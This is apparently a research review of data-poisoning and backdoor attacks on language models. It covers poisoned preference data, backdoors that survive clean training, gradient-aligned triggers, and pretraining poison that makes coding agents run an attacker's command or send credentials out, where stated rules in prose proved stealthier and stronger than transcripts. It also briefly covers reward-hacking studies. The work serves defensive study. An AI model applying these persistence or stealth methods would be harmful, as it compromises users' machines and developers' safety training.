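The published replies suggest that the assistant starts to approve of harmful requests at 5% poison, but may not yet give useful help. Many of the triggered replies are only a few words of agreement. Without the trigger, the assistants trained on 10% poison answered several harmful requests with only an ellipsis. The clean reward model could still score an ellipsis well because the reply is harmless, but users would find such an assistant useless. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their RLHF training was fragile and sometimes produced badly formatted or useless text.

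They also tried SFT alone on data with 5% and 10% poison, and the backdoor did not extend to new requests. They concluded that PPO made it universal. That conclusion does not hold in general, since Souly and colleagues later used SFT to plant a compliance backdoor that worked on harmful requests outside the training data. The later work started from a more capable assistant and used poison with openly compliant answers, whereas the harmful reply in an HH-RLHF pair may be only slightly worse than the safe one.

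### Poisoned feedback without a reward model

With DPO, a swapped label affects the model directly rather than through a reward model. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) poisoned the same harmlessness data for DPO on three models with about 7 billion parameters. When they chose comparisons at random, they again had to poison 4% to 5% of the data. When they chose the comparisons that would affect training most, 0.5% was enough for a similar effect.

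The effect at 0.5% took more than two passes through the data to develop. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's triggered replies on a scale from 1 to 5. After two passes, the average was 2.09 with 0.5% chosen poison, barely above the 1.99 with 0.5% random poison. After five passes, the average with 0.5% chosen poison rose to 3.42, about the same as the 3.43 with 4% random poison.

An outside annotator would find it hard to choose comparisons this well, because Pathmanathan and colleagues used a copy of the target model that they had already trained on the clean data. The best comparisons also differed between models. Those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of theirs. A small amount of poison may not always be enough, either. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by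 Nika and others, who showed that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them.

### Clean training after poisoned feedback

Rando and Tramèr's main experiments show that the poison can pass from the reward model to the assistant. They end once the assistant has the backdoor, so they don't show whether it would survive later training on clean data.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models that Rando and others had backdoored through RLHF. They trained the models with DPO for 1,024 steps of 16 examples, using clean HH-RLHF data without the trigger. A reward model then scored the models' replies, giving safer ones higher scores. Replies to prompts without the trigger scored around 4. Replies to prompts with the trigger improved from −12.9 to −8.7 in one model, from −10.1 to −4.3 in another and from −7.0 to −1.3 in a third. A fourth model hardly changed, and in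 the fifth the backdoor became slightly stronger. They describe this as little or no improvement, which seems to understate the change in the first three models. Still, the trigger kept much of its effect in all five.

Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, almost eliminated a compliance backdoor with clean preference training. They had planted it through SFT, and measured how often the attack succeeded rather than an average score. The models and training also differed, so it is hard to tell why the backdoors planted through RLHF were more durable.

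Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with latent adversarial training. At each training step, they altered the model's internal activations to push it towards a harmful reply, and trained it to prefer the harmless one. They did not need to know the trigger, because they created the harmful tendency inside the model instead of provoking it with a prompt. Triggered replies from all five models then scored between 0 and about 2.8. The developer does need a rough idea of the payload to decide which behaviour to push the model towards. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method could solve the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, though the backdoors they removed came from poisoned feedback.

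### How these attacks differ from poisoned web text

| | *Sleeper Agents* | Poisoned human feedback | 2024 OLMo jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the poison enters | SFT, before safety training | Preference data for safety training | Pretraining data |
| Amount of poison | A large malicious fine-tuning dataset | About 5% of comparisons for PPO | 0.1% of tokens |
| Attacker's access | Control of a fine-tuning stage | Work as an annotator | Text on the public web |
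| Model | Already able to write code | Llama 2, fully pretrained | Trained on 100 billion tokens and often incoherent |
| What safety training did | Used clean data that did not correct the planted behaviour | Included the trigger and rewarded compliance | Taught refusals of similar requests, without the trigger |

The web attacker's poison in OLMo was far more text than the annotator's 2,100 short conversations. But it was mixed with a thousand times as much other text, and all of post-training came afterwards. The annotator's poison was part of the last training stage, when the model could already write fluently.

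Safety training also played a different role in each case. In the feedback attack, safety training itself planted the backdoor, so the attack did not test whether a backdoor can survive it. *Sleeper Agents* did test this, but the backdoor triggered behavior that training a model to refuse does not directly counter. Only the OLMo experiment tested whether a jailbreak planted in pretraining survives refusal training.

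Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, treat large-scale pretraining poisoning as a separate problem from fine-tuning attacks. They argue that it requires different resources and capabilities and that defenders have to make different assumptions.

### Gradient compatibility

More recent studies examine why some backdoors last longer than others under clean training. Part of the reason seems to be that, for some backdoors, changes that improve the model on clean data also happen to strengthen the backdoor.

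The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight in the model increased. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples. A backdoor also has a loss, which is low when the model gives the payload a high probability after the trigger. Clean training does not use this loss, but it changes the same weights, so each step may raise or lower the backdoor's loss.

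Zhan and colleagues express this as an approximation for one small step:

backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η (g_b · g_c)

Here η is the learning rate, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss, and g_c is the gradient of the loss on clean data. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the backdoor and the clean data are compatible, and the clean step strengthens the backdoor.

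Take a made-up model with two weights, a clean gradient of (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01:

| Backdoor gradient | g_b · g_c | Change in backdoor loss | Effect of the clean step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.03 | Strengthens the backdoor |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | None |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | +0.01 | Weakens the backdoor |

In the first row, the clean step lowers both weights, as the backdoor needs. In the last row, the clean step lowers the first weight, but the backdoor needs it to rise. Both effects can occur even if the trigger never appears in the clean data.

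Both gradients change as the weights move, so a backdoor that is compatible with clean training at the start may not survive thousands of steps. The backdoor's initial strength also matters. If its loss starts very low, clean training has to raise it further before the payload stops appearing.

### Aligned triggers in small models

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used this idea to plant longer-lasting backdoors in three Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make the models reply with a fixed sentence declining to answer. They compared an ordinary trigger of rare tokens with their own attack, P-Trojan, which chooses a trigger that brings the backdoor's gradient closer to that of the clean task. The poisoned task was judging whether film reviews were positive. They then fine-tuned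 the models on clean examples of that task, and afterwards on mathematics and programming.

The ordinary backdoor mostly faded. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its success rate fell from 87% to 4% after the clean film reviews and to 2% after the other tasks. The aligned backdoor stayed at 99% to 100% in all three models. Initial strength does not explain the difference. Cui and colleagues also tried a trigger chosen only to produce the payload as reliably as possible, and it started at 100% in every model but ended at 29% or lower.

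The measured compatibility fits the theory less well. Cui and colleagues used cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite gradients to 1 for gradients in the same direction. It was 0.60 for the aligned trigger and 0.20 for the ordinary one, whose success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean training on the film reviews. Because 0.20 is positive, the one-step formula would predict that clean training slightly strengthens the ordinary backdoor. But Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the model's internal representations of tokens, not its weights, and the sign may be different for the weights.

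Alignment with one task also seems to protect a backdoor only while the model is still being trained on that task. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the aligned backdoor stayed at 100% when training on mathematics and programming included some of the old film reviews. Without the reviews, both the backdoor, at 67%, and accuracy on the reviews were lower. A developer who mixes in old data to preserve a model's abilities may therefore also preserve a backdoor.

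Backdoors planted by editing the weights directly can also persist. Cui and colleagues planted one with an existing method, and its success rate stayed near 50% in both larger models throughout the clean training, although the method does not deliberately align gradients.

### Coding agents in October 2026

Zhan and colleagues studied larger models trained as agents that fix software problems. The attacker releases a backdoored model. The trigger is a comment in the code the agent reads, and the payload is a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker. A developer then trains the model on clean tasks, with 3,000 steps of SFT on successful examples followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for solving problems.

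| Model | Before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had almost no further effect. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so one percentage point is one reply. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not know whether this increase would recur.

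Reinforcement learning may have left the backdoor intact partly because it changed the weights so little. It had one-twentieth as many steps as SFT, and its highest learning rate was one-hundredth of the SFT rate. A longer run, or one with a higher learning rate, could have a different result.

More SFT helped mainly when the examples were new. Another 3,100 steps on the same data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17%. Starting from a model near the end of that run, 3,100 steps on previously unused examples lowered it to 2%. The new examples were failed attempts at the tasks, though, so novelty may not be the only reason for the improvement.

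Zhan and colleagues then varied strength and compatibility separately, as far as they could, in versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. When compatibility was nearly constant, the success rate after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among backdoors of similar strength, those more compatible with clean training generally survived better. Compatibility was negative in all three original models, which fits the backdoors' large losses during SFT.

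More of the backdoor survived when the attacker trained the models further before release to raise both properties. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the success rate was 22% for the smallest model, 76% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 36% for the largest. The attacker had no access to the developer's data and used other examples of the same kind of work. Zhan and colleagues also tried P-Trojan on the 7-billion-parameter model, in an earlier version of the experiment whose datasets partly overlapped. Its success rate after SFT was 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary trigger, so it did not show the near-perfect persistence seen in small models.

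The largest model would probably have made a developer suspicious. It solved 101 of 300 benchmark problems before the attacker planted the backdoor and 20 afterwards, and clean training did not restore its ability.

The attackers in both studies could measure gradients because they had the model's weights. Someone who posts poison on the web can still choose a payload they expect ordinary training to reinforce, but they can't test it on the model or adjust the backdoor before release.

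## The 2026 agent experiment: stating a rule compared with showing examples

The copying and jailbreak poisons in the 2024 OLMo experiment were both demonstration poison, sample conversations that show the trigger followed by the payload. An attacker could instead use declaration poison, which states the rule linking trigger and payload in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues compared the two in 2026 on agents that write computer commands, and declaration poison worked far better. With the more effective of their two triggers, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests after declaration poisoning, compared with 3.2% after demonstration poisoning.

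### Training the agents

Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public corpus of web text. The models used the design of Qwen3, an open model family. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, as in the 2024 experiment, and the poison consisted of about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. The largest model had about 25 training tokens per parameter, compared with 14 for the largest model in the OLMo experiment.

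Post-training used clean data and had three stages. The first was SFT, with five passes over about 128,500 examples, half of them command-line tasks and half general conversation and reasoning, plus about 15,100 safety examples. The second was DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe replies. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose answers a program could check.

This last stage used a method called GRPO. For each task, the model wrote 16 replies, and the method compared each reply's score r with the scores of the others:

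advantage of reply i = rᵢ − average score of the other 15 replies

If four of the 16 replies are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, a correct reply has an advantage of 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 and a wrong one has 0 − 4/15 ≈ −0.27. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The tasks did not contain the trigger, so the payload would almost never have appeared among the 16 replies.

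The finished agents were fairly simple, since their reinforcement learning covered only tasks that take a single reply. On ordinary requests, the poisoned models were as accurate as unpoisoned ones at every stage.

### Two kinds of poison document

The payload was always the same command, which would run the attacker's code on the user's machine. As a harmless example, suppose the attacker wants the agent to print today's date whenever a request mentions a folder called "orchard".

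A demonstration document would be a made-up session in which a user asks the agent to count the files in the orchard folder and the agent replies with the command that prints the date. Other documents would show different requests about the folder, all with the same reply.

A declaration document would state the rule without showing a session. A short article on office routines might mention in passing that work in an orchard folder starts with printing the date. A forum post or manual page might mention the same routine. To act on these documents, the model has to apply a statement about orchard folders to a later request, in a format that none of them used.

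Declaration poison is also harder to filter out, because a developer can search a corpus for agent transcripts more easily than for an odd claim in a normal-looking article. It still produced a stronger backdoor than poisoned transcripts did, although Hu and colleagues point out that one might expect the stealthier attack to be weaker.

### Two triggers

One trigger was a rare, meaningless string. The 1,000 tasks were ordinary, such as finding recently changed files. In the main test, the string appeared in a snippet attached to the user's task, such as a log excerpt or a colleague's message, so an attacker would have to get it into something the agent reads. Putting the string at a random point in the task instead made little difference.

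The other trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. Someone who works with such files would type these paths in their normal work, so the attacker does not have to insert the trigger, but also cannot control who activates the backdoor or when.

Hu and colleagues tested this trigger with 995 requests to set up software or machines, using paths that did not appear in the poison. After SFT, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the payload on 92.0% of these requests, compared with 92.2% when the paths came from the poison. The model had therefore learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths.

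Part of the gap between the two triggers may come from the tasks used to test them. Setting up a machine often involves running a script from elsewhere, so the payload is a plausible reply to a setup request. The tasks for the rare string deliberately excluded download and installation requests, so the payload was out of place there, and the model also had an obvious correct command to give instead.

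The rare string also has better controls than the path trigger. When a neutral identifier replaced the string, the models trained on declaration poison gave the payload in at most 0.06% of replies after post-training. The path trigger has no matching control with a neutral path. The poisoned models never gave the payload on a standard set of 300 shell requests, but a model that had partly learned to give it for setup requests in general might have passed that check too.

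### Results for the largest model

Hu and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each request. Pass@32 is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 replies contains the payload, and Pass@1 is the share of all replies that contain it. These results are for the 4-billion-parameter model after the last stage of training, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, with the lowest and highest of the three in brackets.

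| Poison | Trigger | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | File path | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Declaration | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| Demonstration | File path | 3.2% (1.4–5.9) | 0.1% (0.1–0.3) |
| Demonstration | Rare string | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) |

Unpoisoned models scored 0.0% on every test, so even the 3.2% is a real effect of the poison.

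The scores count replies that include the command, but the command was not run. A language model checked samples from the declaration-poisoned models and classified 98.5% of the commands produced with the path trigger, and 93.7% of those produced with the rare string, as commands that would work as written.

### Why Pass@1 and Pass@32 differ

Pass@32 is much higher because it requires only one success in 32 replies. If each reply has a 2% chance of containing the payload, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 48%, by the formula for repeated samples in the copying experiment.

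That calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of producing the payload, but the published results suggest that the chance varies. In the model that responded most to the rare string, 3.96% of replies contained the payload. If that rate had applied to every request, Pass@32 would have been about 73%, but it was 20.0%. All the successes came from a fifth of the requests, where on average about six of the 32 replies contained the payload. Trying again therefore helps an attacker much less than the calculation suggests.

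Which measure matters more depends on the attack. An agent usually answers a triggered request once, so Pass@1 is closer to the risk one user faces on one occasion. With a Pass@1 of 50.9%, the path trigger would work about half the time. Pass@32 is more relevant when the same request comes up repeatedly, for instance across a large company, because the attacker may need the command to run only once. The two measures differ greatly for the rare string, and its Pass@1 of 1.8% is probably the better guide to what one user would experience.

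### Model size, random seeds and stages of training

The next table gives Pass@32 for declaration poison at each size and stage. The last column is the range over the three seeds after reinforcement learning.

| Trigger | Parameters | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Range after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
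| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

The averages after post-training rise with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect the much larger production models to be at least as vulnerable, though they stress that they lacked the resources to test this. Three sizes are not much to extrapolate from. Results also varied widely between seeds, and the best 0.6-billion-parameter model scored higher on the path trigger than the worst 1.7-billion-parameter one. A single training run at each size could easily have ranked the sizes in the wrong order.

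The backdoor mostly became visible after SFT, even though one would expect SFT to damage it. The base models had not learned the chat format and scored about zero even on ordinary command-line requests, so most could not answer a request with the attacker's command either. SFT taught them to reply with commands, which allowed the association learned in pretraining to affect their replies. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model that reached 85% with the path trigger before any SFT, while the other two models with the same poison stayed below 5%. A developer who tested only the base model would have missed most of these backdoors, even with the right trigger.

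DPO changed almost nothing. Reinforcement learning left the path backdoor about as strong as before but cut the rare-string rates by a quarter to nearly a half. The reason is unclear, but practice at giving the correct command for a shell task may make an out-of-place command less likely, whether or not the practice tasks contain the trigger.

### Fewer poison documents

Hu and colleagues also tried less poison, with one run per setting. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 high-end GPUs, so repeating every run would have been expensive. All these runs used declaration poison:

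| Parameters | Trigger | Poison documents | Training tokens | Pass@32 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 100 billion | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 100 billion | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 40 billion | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 15 billion | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 2,500 | 40 billion | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 100 billion | 0.0% |

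The claim that the backdoor persists at very low poisoning rates is based on the result for 2,500 documents, a rate of 0.0005%. With the trigger, the model gave the payload on 14 of 1,000 requests, or in about 22 of 32,000 replies. It never gave the payload without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is tiny. It is also larger than the effect of 50,000 documents, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to noise from single runs.

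A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poison documents in a shorter run did better than all three models of the same size trained on ten times as many. This may also be chance, but it at least shows that one run is weak evidence of how much poison an attacker needs.

None of the five runs with 250 documents produced the payload even once after post-training. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 was for gibberish before post-training, and these runs are a direct reason not to apply it to a more specific payload in a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues also used documents about eight times as long.

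### Belief or response pattern

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a response pattern, in which a certain command follows a certain trigger, while declarations teach what they call a belief, an association that the model can use in many settings. Clean SFT conversations may easily overwrite the pattern because they show other responses in similar situations. They also train the model to follow instructions in the chat template, but nothing in them corrects the association.

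They offer this as one possible explanation, and the results neither confirm it nor rule it out. If SFT had overwritten a working pattern, the demonstration backdoor should have been stronger before SFT than after. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the path trigger, it instead rose from 0.0% before SFT to 3.3% after. This comparison is weak because the base models could barely handle the test. Prompting them in the same format as the poison documents would be a fairer test of what they had learned.

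The 2024 copying backdoor counts against this explanation because it was planted through demonstrations and survived both SFT and DPO. Demonstrations also work well when the attacker can put them in the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues used them to plant a compliance backdoor, and *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can effectively poison the interaction data that developers collect to fine-tune agents. Demonstrations did badly in this experiment, which planted a fixed command in pretraining, but they are not a weak method in general.

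The format of the documents may explain part of the difference. A model has to transfer what it learns from a made-up session to the developer's chat template, whereas a statement in an article isn't in a session format. A prose document may also mention the trigger and the payload several times, while a session has only one reply. If so, the same number of poison tokens would repeat the link between trigger and payload more often in prose.

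Asking the finished agents about the trigger in plain conversation could test the belief explanation. An agent that had learned the rule as a fact should be able to describe it, and should use it in situations quite unlike those in the poison.

### What other experiments found about stated rules

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests of this kind in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that all treated a false statement as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. A model trained on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven. For most statements, the model also stuck to the falsehood when another model argued against it for several turns.

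Statements that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A link between a meaningless string and a command contradicts no such knowledge, so it would be one of the easier things to plant this way.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar divide using reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of solving the task. They trained a model on documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reward hack. Afterwards, the model reasoned more about consequences when answering ethical questions, so the new association had survived later training. Other documents presented reward hacking as acceptable, to try to prevent the broader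 misbehaviour that tends to follow from learning it. The model endorsed this message when asked, but after learning to reward hack it misbehaved more than a model trained without the documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association much more reliably than they can override an old one.

The strongest evidence against relying on stated rules comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about a fictional shipping service whose dispatchers follow a charter, even when a cheaper crew is available. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured price cut this to 13%, although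 the model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation.

Baines and colleagues also removed the documents that showed dispatchers following two of the rules and replaced them with descriptions of those rules. The models then followed the two rules less often, which seems to contradict the agent experiment. But the examples in the removed documents were ordinary text with no user and assistant turns, whereas the demonstration poison for the agents consisted of transcripts. Both results would make sense if examples help but the transcript format hurts.

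Some evidence suggests that training on documents makes a behaviour more durable. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One learned a behaviour from SFT alone, and the other was first trained on documents about the principles behind it. Further training on unrelated, harmless data eroded the behaviour much less in the second version. However, this was a single run, and both versions were also trained on examples.

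### A jailbreak stated as a rule

The 2024 jailbreak poison consisted of demonstrations, which did badly in the agent experiment, so its failure does not show that a jailbreak stated as a rule would fail. In the example of the assistant that must not reveal how films end, a poison that states the rule would be articles describing an assistant that gives endings away whenever the trigger follows a question. Like the "Sure" poison, these articles would teach the model that it may comply, and they would not need to include any endings.

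Hu and colleagues did not test whether this would work, and the survival of their backdoor is little evidence either way. Their safety data taught the models to refuse harmful requests, but the triggered requests in their tests were ordinary computing tasks, so safety training did not discourage the payload the way it would discourage a jailbreak.

The closest experiment is an older one, *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023). Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant refused to give medical advice, and added statements that it should give advice about certain body parts that the conversations did not mention. The statements raised the log-odds of agreeing to help by 0.58, which would take a 1% chance of agreeing to about 1.8% (the paper gives 3%). They consider the effect too weak to matter in practice. In a separate task with models of up to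 175 billion parameters, the influence of such statements grew surprisingly little with model size.

This suggests that refusals would usually override a stated exception, as the price examples overrode the charter. But neither experiment had a trigger. The price examples showed the model what to do in the same kind of case as the test, whereas refusals in clean safety data never include the attacker's string. A model could learn to refuse and still keep the rule that the string is an exception. The agent experiment's post-training already includes the safety examples needed to test this, so researchers would mainly have to change the poison and pretrain the models again.

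## Why context extraction persisted and the jailbreak did not

Zhang and colleagues gave the copying and jailbreak poisons the same share of the pretraining data and followed both with the same post-training, so neither factor alone can explain the different results. The two OLMo experiments differed in payload, in the length and number of poison documents, and in scoring. None of the studies described so far varied these one at a time, but several resemble the OLMo experiments in some respects and not others, which helps narrow the explanation.

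The table below includes the OLMo models trained by Zhang and colleagues, the command-line agent trained by Hu and colleagues, the Pythia and Llama 3.1 models trained by Souly and colleagues, and the group of four models trained by Sanderson and colleagues. The length trigger comes from *MetaBackdoor*, and the insecure code comes from *Sleeper Agents*.

| Model and stage of poisoning | Payload | Poison form | Dose | Later training | Outcome |
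|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, pretraining | Copy the user's message | Demonstrations | 0.1% of tokens | SFT, DPO | Persisted |
| OLMo, pretraining | Comply with harmful requests | Demonstrations | 0.1% of tokens | SFT, DPO | No measurable rise in unsafe replies |
| OLMo, pretraining | Gibberish | Demonstrations | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | SFT, DPO | Persisted |
| OLMo, pretraining | Favour a brand or false fact (no trigger) | Demonstrations | 0.1% of tokens | SFT, DPO | Persisted |
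| 4B agent, pretraining | Fixed command after a file path | Declarations | 0.1% of tokens | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 92.7% Pass@32 |
| 4B agent, pretraining | Fixed command after a file path | Demonstrations | 0.1% of tokens | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 3.2% Pass@32 |
| Pythia, resumed pretraining | Switch to German | Documents that turn German after the trigger | Enough for almost 100% success | 2,000 examples opposing the switch | Almost 0% |
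| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Comply with harmful requests | Demonstrations | Varied | 100,000 ordinary instructions | Almost 0% |
| Four Llama and Qwen models, SFT | Comply with harmful requests | Demonstrations | 90 examples | DPO or PPO on safety preferences | Almost 0% |
| Model with a length trigger, SFT | Copy the system prompt | Demonstrations | Ten system prompts paired with long messages | News classification | About 40% |
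| *Sleeper Agents*, SFT | Insecure code | Demonstrations | A large dataset | Safety training | Persisted |

No single factor in the table explains the outcomes. The compliance backdoors all persisted poorly, but so did the harmless switch to German, and the same command persisted well when taught by one kind of poison document and poorly when taught by another. The amount of poison doesn't predict the outcomes well either. The gibberish backdoor persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens, and worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, whereas a hundred million tokens of jailbreak poison did not measurably raise the rate of unsafe responses.

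Three of the five explanations considered here come from researchers. Zhang and colleagues have suggested at different times that safety training opposed the jailbreak and that the models weren't capable enough to learn it. Hu and colleagues attribute the weakness of their demonstration poison to its form. The other two explanations are inferences from the published results. The trigger may have done little to help the model predict harmful answers, and the scoring may have made the gap look larger than it was.

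### Contrast: how much the trigger adds

Pretraining strengthens a model's response to a trigger only as far as the trigger helps predict the text that follows. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues divide payloads by whether a pretrained model already tends to produce them. Before alignment, harmful text is the expected continuation of a harmful request, so they call it "in-distribution". Copying the context, writing gibberish and changing language are unusual replies at every stage of training. They use this distinction to explain why they could not measure a jailbreak backdoor during pretraining. It may also explain why a jailbreak is hard to plant in the OLMo results, but that is an inference.

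The contrast can be expressed as the amount by which the trigger lowers the model's loss on the payload:

gain = log p(reply | prompt, trigger) − log p(reply | prompt)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat makes the reply about 2.7 times as probable. Suppose that a reply has 50 tokens and that every token has the same probability. These numbers are invented:

| Reply | Probability per token, no trigger | Probability per token, trigger | Loss, no trigger | Loss, trigger | Gain |
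|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the prompt | 0.05 | 0.95 | 149.8 nats | 2.6 nats | 147.2 nats |
| Harmful answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 60.2 nats | 55.4 nats | 4.8 nats |

The trigger removes nearly all of the loss on the copied text but only about 8% of the loss on the harmful answer. This is partly because a copying trigger determines the whole reply, while a harmful request has many possible answers and the trigger doesn't indicate which words will come next.

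A gain of 5 nats still makes that exact answer about 117 times as probable, and the poison contained perhaps half a million such documents. The longer jailbreak replies also narrow the gap. The published jailbreak example has a reply of about 190 tokens, compared with about 10 in the published copying example. With the invented probabilities and roughly three million copying documents, the total gain would be about 88 million nats for copying and 9 million for the jailbreak, a ratio of about 10, down from 31 in the table.

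Measurements on other models suggest that 0.30 is not too high a starting point for a harmful answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of each next token in a harmful answer and a refusal to each of 256 harmful instructions, using the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For both kinds of reply, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening tokens and levelled off at around 0.5. From that level, a trigger can add at most log 2, or 0.7 nats, per token, though it can add more on the less probable opening tokens. The OLMo models had much less training, so their probabilities were presumably lower throughout.

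A jailbreak trigger also has little to switch off during pretraining, because the model has not yet learned to refuse reliably. Souly and colleagues' compliance backdoor in Llama fits this account. Llama already refused harmful requests, and a few dozen poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to change refusals into answers. The gibberish backdoor fits too, since random characters are very unlikely without the trigger and the attack worked at the lowest doses.

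The agent experiment does not fit this explanation, because demonstrations planted the attacker's command far less well than declarations did, even though the command was equally unusual in both kinds of poison document. The brand preferences are also hard to reconcile with it. Favoring one printer brand over another requires at most a modest change in probability, yet the preference persisted.

A backdoor may even be easier to remove when the trigger changes the model's behavior sharply. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team from those behind the OLMo and query-extraction experiments, compared the first-token probabilities of a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B with and without the trigger. They used a symmetric KL divergence, which averages the difference measured in both directions. The divergence was large for an existing jailbreak backdoor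 planted by fine-tuning. When they retrained the model on refusals, the divergence fell considerably and the attack's success rate fell from 97.1% to 14.4%. They describe this as an association, not evidence that divergence causes removal. The divergence would have to fall anyway once the model refused requests both with and without the trigger.

Contrast therefore seems to explain how easily a model learns a backdoor better than it explains how long the backdoor lasts. For example, Pythia learned almost perfectly to switch to German, an unusual reply, but 2,000 examples nearly eliminated the behavior.

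### Opposition: what post-training works against

One explanation is that the models learned both backdoors, but safety training removed only the jailbreak. Safety training directly discourages harmful compliance, while little in ordinary post-training discourages models from repeating their context. Zhang and colleagues favoured this explanation in 2024 and dropped it in 2025.

The reuse of prompts cannot explain why only one backdoor persisted, because both poisons took their prompts from datasets that reappeared in post-training, OpenAssistant for context extraction and HH-RLHF for the jailbreak. SFT even worked against context extraction to some extent, because the probabilities of all possible replies to a question add up to 1. Training that made a real answer more likely therefore made a copy of the question less likely.

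Training opposed the jailbreak more broadly than it opposed context extraction, though. Refusals on many topics teach a general response to harmful requests, while an answer about European countries doesn't teach the model to avoid repeating text in general. DPO also made the less safe of two replies in the safety data less likely, whereas the rejected OpenAssistant replies were usually just worse answers and presumably almost never copies of the context. But DPO did not decide the outcome, since the jailbreak had already failed after SFT alone.

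*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* gives unusually direct support for the opposition explanation because it measured both behaviours in one model trained on one set of safety examples. Refusal training greatly reduced a Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests but not its leakage of private queries. The retraining in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* also supports this explanation. Besides the backdoor that fell to 14.4%, it reduced a conventional fine-tuned jailbreak backdoor from 95.2% to 0.0%.

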